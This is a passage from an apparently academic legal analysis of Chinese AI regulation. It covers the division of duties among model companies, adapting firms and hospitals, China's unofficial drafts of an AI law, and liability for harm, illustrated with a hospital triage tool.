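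For this remedy to work, somebody has to decide which purposes are high-risk. The AI Act lists them, but the Interim Measures only call for supervision by category and grade. The parties also need a way to settle disagreements. A hospital short of nurses might accept an error rate that its patients would not, and the firm has a commercial reason to agree with the hospital. Liu counts affected persons among the parties, but a patient arriving in an emergency can hardly negotiate the terms of a tool. A patients' representative or the health regulator would have to do so beforehand.

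The model company may not take part, because it earns nothing from the small firm's download and may have thousands of similar users. The firm and the hospital can still test the tool's behaviour, which is often the most important thing to know, but finding its cause will be harder. Any change to the model, the tool or the hospital's procedures could also make the assessment out of date.

### Transparency for users and patients

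The information in Liu's third remedy is about the finished system, so most of it would come from the firm that built the system. The firm would tell the hospital how it tested the tool and where the tool performs badly, and the hospital would pass the relevant points on to nurses and patients. A nurse needs to know that the tool is unreliable for certain symptoms. A patient may find it more useful to know that AI helped set the waiting order and that a person can review the decision.

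China's labelling rules require visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, mainly so that people know where the content came from. A nurse who saw the label "AI-generated" beside a triage score would still not know whether to trust the score.

Disclosure also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the information. Nurses on a busy shift may follow the tool's ranking even after a warning. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, would therefore give professional users in high-risk settings duties of their own, including managing risks, checking the quality of their inputs and keeping systems up to date. These duties suit the hospital better than the individual nurse, who may have had no say in buying the tool. The patient also needs a way to challenge the result. Zou and Zhang find that the Interim Measures let users complain but provide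 no appeal against a provider that restricts or ends their access, and someone affected by a tool that others use has even less recourse.

### Monitoring and response

Liu's fourth remedy is to improve how the parties jointly monitor and respond to risks. This requires information to pass from users back to developers. A nurse who noticed that the tool kept underrating women with heart attacks would tell the hospital, which would suspend that function and inform the firm. The firm could run the same cases through the original model. If the original made similar mistakes, the firm would alert the model company, which could warn others using the model and publish a corrected version. If only the adapted version failed, the firm's own training data would be the more likely cause.

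Pi recommends this two-way communication because many harms appear only after a model is built into products that many people use. The Interim Measures already require providers to correct and report illegal content, but this duty may not cover a wrong triage score, which is not illegal content in the ordinary sense. Under the AI Act, the hospital would report a serious incident to the firm and the authorities, but the Act does not require the firm to tell the company that trained the model.

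Other countries have similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys rules on evaluation, prohibited practices, systemic risk assessment and serious incident reporting. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in each area, but only five had substantial coverage of all four. The United Arab Emirates had 32 provisions but none on reporting serious incidents, and South Korea had only one on this.

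Any reporting system also has to overcome the parties' reluctance to report, since the hospital may fear complaints from patients and the firm may fear losing customers. The system may also have to include more parties. Zhang Qinyu and Wang Shuyao (2026) argue in *大模型代理的风险治理* that when AI agents act for people, legal rights and duties still depend on relations among users, AI operators and outside service providers. If the triage tool could also order blood tests through another company's software, that company would have to join the reporting system too.

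### Accountability, small firms and open weights

Shared duties could make it easier for everyone to blame someone else. After a patient's death, the hospital might blame the firm's tests, the firm might blame the model company's documentation, and the model company might cite a licence that disclaims responsibility. But treating one company as the sole "provider" does not guarantee accountability either, if that company must answer for training it could not control. Liu Xuerong (2024), in *从失范到规范*, proposes separating the model, its specialised versions and the final service, then tracing a problem back through these layers.

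Liu Jinrui's principle of roles and abilities supports the same approach, but a law would need to be more specific. It could make one party answerable for each task and require others to help. For example, the firm could be answerable for testing the triage tool and the hospital for supervising its use. Doing this for every kind of risk would be much harder, since Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) count 23 types in *Risks of large language models misalignment*. A clear division of tasks also wouldn't settle who must compensate the patient, which is a separate question of liability.

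The burden on small firms is a more serious problem for Liu. A large model company can spread the cost of documentation over many customers, but the triage firm may serve only one hospital. Pi warns that strict duties on firms adapting models could harm start-ups while sparing the big companies that have the data and computing power. Zou and Zhang, however, would give foundation model companies more room to experiment and scrutinise the services built on their models more closely. They would soften that scrutiny with safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it has taken specified steps.

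Zou and Zhang's approach has the advantage that regulators can see what a finished service does, whereas a model in development may have thousands of possible uses. But however closely regulators watch the triage firm, it cannot inspect training data that the model company keeps secret. A better compromise would combine Liu's information duties with a safe harbour for small firms that test their products and report problems. In 2016, Liu proposed a similar bargain for operators of critical infrastructure.

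Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders test the model without asking its maker, but enforcement is weakest once the weights are public. A company that provides a model through an API can block a customer or change the model for everyone. It can't do this to a copy on a hospital's server, and the firm that adapted that copy might remove the original safeguards or ignore a correction. The duties most likely to work are therefore those the model company can carry out before release, such as testing and documentation, and those that bind identifiable organisations using the model. Regulators can find the hospital and the firm that sold it the tool, but they would be much less likely to find an anonymous developer abroad who had altered the same model.

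## Expert drafts of an AI law, liability for harm and Liu's reported role

Liu's remedies for large models would need legislation. Chinese scholars have written two complete drafts of an AI law, the Model Law and the Scholars' Draft, which show how some of his remedies might look in a statute. Both drafts also deal with who pays when AI causes harm, which none of Liu's four remedies covers.

### Two unofficial drafts

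A CASS research group led by Zhou Hui published version 1.0 of the Model Law on 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect. More drafters joined as version 2.0 followed in April 2024 and version 3.0 in June 2025. The experts behind version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and some of them advised the government on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). CASS and the Internet Society of China hosted the launch conference for version 2.0, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024).

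Seven people from six universities and a government research institute released the Scholars' Draft in Beijing on 16 March 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The translation's introduction calls it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which could lead readers to mistake it for an official text, but the Chinese title describes it as a proposal from scholars.

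Neither text is a government bill. Bills normally reach the legislature's Standing Committee from the State Council or one of the legislature's own bodies. Scholars cannot submit them and can only hope that officials borrow from their work. The Personal Information Protection Law shows how uncertain that is. A government office asked a CASS team to work on such a law, and the team finished a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and little of the draft survives in the 2021 law, as Graham Webster recounts in Webster and Zhou's *Forum* (2023), a collection of comments on the Model Law. Wang and colleagues cite the same law as proof that experts have substantially shaped Chinese legislation. Both accounts can be true, since scholars may influence a law for years after legislators abandon their draft.

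The two groups also work together. Zhou Hui and six of the seven Scholars' Draft authors contributed to a symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), on whether an AI law is necessary and feasible. The editors wrote that most academics now favoured speeding up AI legislation, but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules.

### What the records show about Liu's part

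The Scholars' Draft names its seven drafters, and Liu is not among them. Whether he helped draft the Model Law is less clear. DigiChina's translation of version 1.0 credits the CASS research group and names no individual drafters. Wang and colleagues cite version 2.0 only as the work of Zhou Hui "and others".

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists 30 creators, including a "LIU, Jinrui". This may be the Liu Jinrui of the China Law Society, but the list gives no affiliations or Chinese characters, and several different Chinese names become "Jinrui" in English letters. A list with affiliations, or a statement from Liu or Zhou Hui, would settle whether they are the same person. The names after Zhou Hui's are in roughly alphabetical order, so Liu's place in the list doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The record also doesn't show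 which articles he worked on or whether he had anything to do with earlier versions.

### The Model Law beside Liu's proposals

The comparison below is the author's own, not one made by Liu or the drafters. It uses version 1.0, which came out before Liu's 2025 article, so any resemblance is not evidence that the article influenced the draft. Later versions kept the general design. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) describes version 2.0 as requiring licences for AI on the negative list and registration for all other AI, and the record of version 3.0 describes a similar system. Wang and colleagues report that version 2.0 added an ethics committee, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety. None of these summaries covers the text article by article, so the details below apply only to version 1.0.

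**Permits and filing.** Article 23 requires a permit from a new national AI office for products and services on the negative list, and only filing for all others. The permit covers research and development as well as sale, so a company might need one before it started training a model. The office would normally have 45 days to decide, and the person in charge of the applicant would have to be a Chinese citizen. Liu's four remedies do not include a permit, though his 2021 scheme did require official permission to export important data. That scheme also banned certain uses of data analysis. The Model Law's negative list differs from those bans because a company can obtain permission for anything on it. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer writing in Webster and Zhou's forum, pointed out that the draft has no list of prohibited applications.

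Version 1.0 also leaves it to the AI office to draw up the negative list. The office would consider how important a product is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained or used it. The Data Security Law grades data by almost the same test. The test suits data better than AI, because a hospital's triage tool can endanger a patient even when nobody has attacked or misused it.

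**Notices between developers and providers.** Article 34 comes closest to Liu's idea of joint monitoring. A provider that has a security incident must notify the developer, who must investigate immediately. If the problem arose during development, the developer must warn the other providers and suspend the product until it has solved the problem. In the hospital example, the small firm would have to tell the model company about the missed heart attacks if they count as a security incident, a term the draft does not define. But the hospital has no duty to tell the firm about them, and the model company cannot suspend copies that others have downloaded.

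Article 38 of the Model Law makes the provider responsible for managing risk throughout a product's life. The developer must manage risks during training and testing and give the provider its risk records. Those records would include some of the information Liu wants model companies to disclose. The article would apply to the triage tool even if only nurses used it, because the Model Law covers commercial products as well as services for the public. Liu would go further by having the parties assess high-risk uses together. Article 38 gives the hospital no role in the assessment, although the hospital knows its patients best.

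Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum, thought the draft would stop developers from using contract terms or business secrets to avoid responsibility. The draft's wording only partly supports this. Developers must share their records "while guaranteeing that trade secrets are protected", so a model company could still withhold the training data details the firm most needs.

**Duties of foundation model developers.** Article 43 requires companies that develop foundation models, roughly what Liu calls large models, to help other developers and providers meet their obligations. They must also publish rules for using the model, cut off anyone who seriously breaks the law, set up a supervisory body composed mainly of outsiders, and issue an annual social responsibility report. The duty to help fits Liu's principle of roles and abilities. His four remedies don't include outside supervisors.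 Adding them might improve the remedies, because a company that assesses its own model has reason to play down what it finds. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot cut off offenders who run their own copies, and Chen criticised version 1.0 for failing to treat open-source models separately. Later versions addressed open-source governance, and version 3.0 added incentives for it.

### Who pays for the harm

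Under Article 66 of the Model Law, a developer or provider that breaches its duties under the law must compensate anyone whose rights its AI has damaged, unless it proves that it was not at fault. Normally the injured person has to prove fault, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's computers. Article 66 shifts that burden to the company only if it has breached a duty.

Suppose the triage tool gives a woman with a heart attack a low priority, and she suffers lasting damage while she waits. If the small firm never tested the tool on women without chest pain, she could argue that it had neglected its duties to test the product and identify risks. The firm would have to prove that it was not at fault, perhaps by showing that the model company had given it false test results. The model company could also be liable if it had refused to supply its risk records. If both companies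 had done everything the law required, neither would owe her anything under Article 66. The article doesn't specify how two companies at fault would split the damages.

The hospital is a user of the AI, and Article 66 covers only developers and providers. The patient could still sue the hospital under the Civil Code, which makes a hospital liable for harm to patients caused by its own fault or that of its staff.

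The Scholars' Draft has a stricter rule for "critical AI", which includes AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity. The triage tool would probably qualify. Under Article 85, the provider of critical AI must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault, and the patient does not first have to identify a duty the provider breached. For other AI, the provider pays only if it breached its duties. Wang and colleagues describe the stricter rule as a burden on developers, but Article 85 names only providers. All five of their names also appear among the creators of Model Law 3.0, so they are probably participants in the debate, though their comparison if anything favours the Scholars' Draft.

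| Party in the hospital example | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm that sold the tool | Pays if it breached a duty, unless it proves it was not at fault | Pays unless it proves it was not at fault, if the tool is critical AI |
| Company that published the model | Same rule as the small firm | Largely exempt if the model is free and open-source |
| Hospital | Outside Article 66, but liable under ordinary medical law | Pays if it was at fault |

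The Scholars' Draft is also more specific about the hospital. Article 72 allows medical staff to use AI decisions only as a reference, so a hospital that let the tool set the waiting order without a nurse's judgement would find it hard to deny fault. The draft would also let people whose interests an AI decision may seriously affect demand an explanation and ask for a human to take part in a new decision. Version 1.0 of the Model Law gives the right to an explanation to users, which here would mean the hospital and not the patient. The Scholars' Draft also allows punitive damages in serious cases, which might include one where the firm knew about the tool's weakness and sold it without taking any precautions.

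The draft is much less strict with the model company. Under Article 90, a foundation model provider shares liability only if it knew, or should have known, that someone was using the model illegally and did nothing. Open-source models are exempt even from this liability, and Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI from the whole law. The exemption protects researchers who publish their work and cannot afford a compliance department. It would also protect a very large company that gave away a powerful model, leaving the small firm responsible for training it never saw. Liu's article objects to much the same gap in existing Chinese rules.

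Version 3.0 of the Model Law adds a safe harbour that limits liability for generative AI, partly for cases where the cause of harm is uncertain or many parties share responsibility. The triage case has both features. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (April 2025) reported on an updated academic proposal that would strengthen the safe harbour for generative AI services accused of infringement. A safe harbour gives a small firm some certainty about what it must do, but if it covered physical injuries, it could leave the patient to bear her own loss unless insurance or a compensation fund paid. The Scholars' Draft encourages insurance and would let injured people claim from the insurer first.

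In 2016, Liu proposed limiting infrastructure operators' liability, which suggests some sympathy for safe harbours but does not show how he would divide liability for a model's mistakes.

### Official progress and the case for a single law

The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 both included a draft AI law to be submitted to the Standing Committee. The Standing Committee's own 2024 plan listed only preparatory work on the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026 again mention AI legislation, but no official draft has appeared, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. It also notes that the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law gives regulators a statutory basis for further rules but does not itself impose detailed duties on companies.

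Wang Yi (2026), an editor at the CASS Institute of Law, argues for a dedicated AI statute in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*. Wang Yi says legislators have tried to balance efficiency, safety and innovation as if more of one must mean less of another. In Wang Yi's view, a law built around trust could reconcile the three, because people use technology more readily when they know their rights and can get a remedy. Hard choices would remain, since longer testing may make nurses trust a triage tool more but still delays a tool that could help patients now. Wang Yi also makes a stronger, practical argument that China has scattered its AI rules across many laws without a common purpose, so some activities escape regulation and others are regulated twice.

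Mei Xiaying, by contrast, thinks it is too early for a single AI law. Wang and colleagues favour interpreting existing law, testing rules in local pilots and passing small, targeted laws while a general one develops. In *Legal Landscapes*, Raymond Wang, Zan Zhu and colleagues at the law firm Shihui Partners call China's current piecemeal method a "small-incision" approach. Chen, in the forum on the Model Law, asks which harms from AI existing laws cannot address. Until legislators can answer that, a general law may mostly repeat what other statutes require.

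A single law would not necessarily end the overlap between regulators either. Mingli Shi, also writing in the forum, uses the Chinese image of nine dragons governing the water to describe many agencies claiming authority over the same thing. The Model Law proposes a national AI office, but Shi warns that this would reduce the overlap only if the office had real powers and existing agencies gave up some of theirs. The Scholars' Draft leaves supervision with existing departments and adds a body to coordinate them. This arrangement is easier to set up but may settle fewer disputes.

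Liability is one area where new departmental rules are not enough. The Civil Code allows courts to presume fault only where a law provides for it, so the CAC could extend the Interim Measures to the hospital's triage tool but could not give the patient the benefit of Article 66. The legislature would have to do that, though it could use a short amendment to an existing statute.
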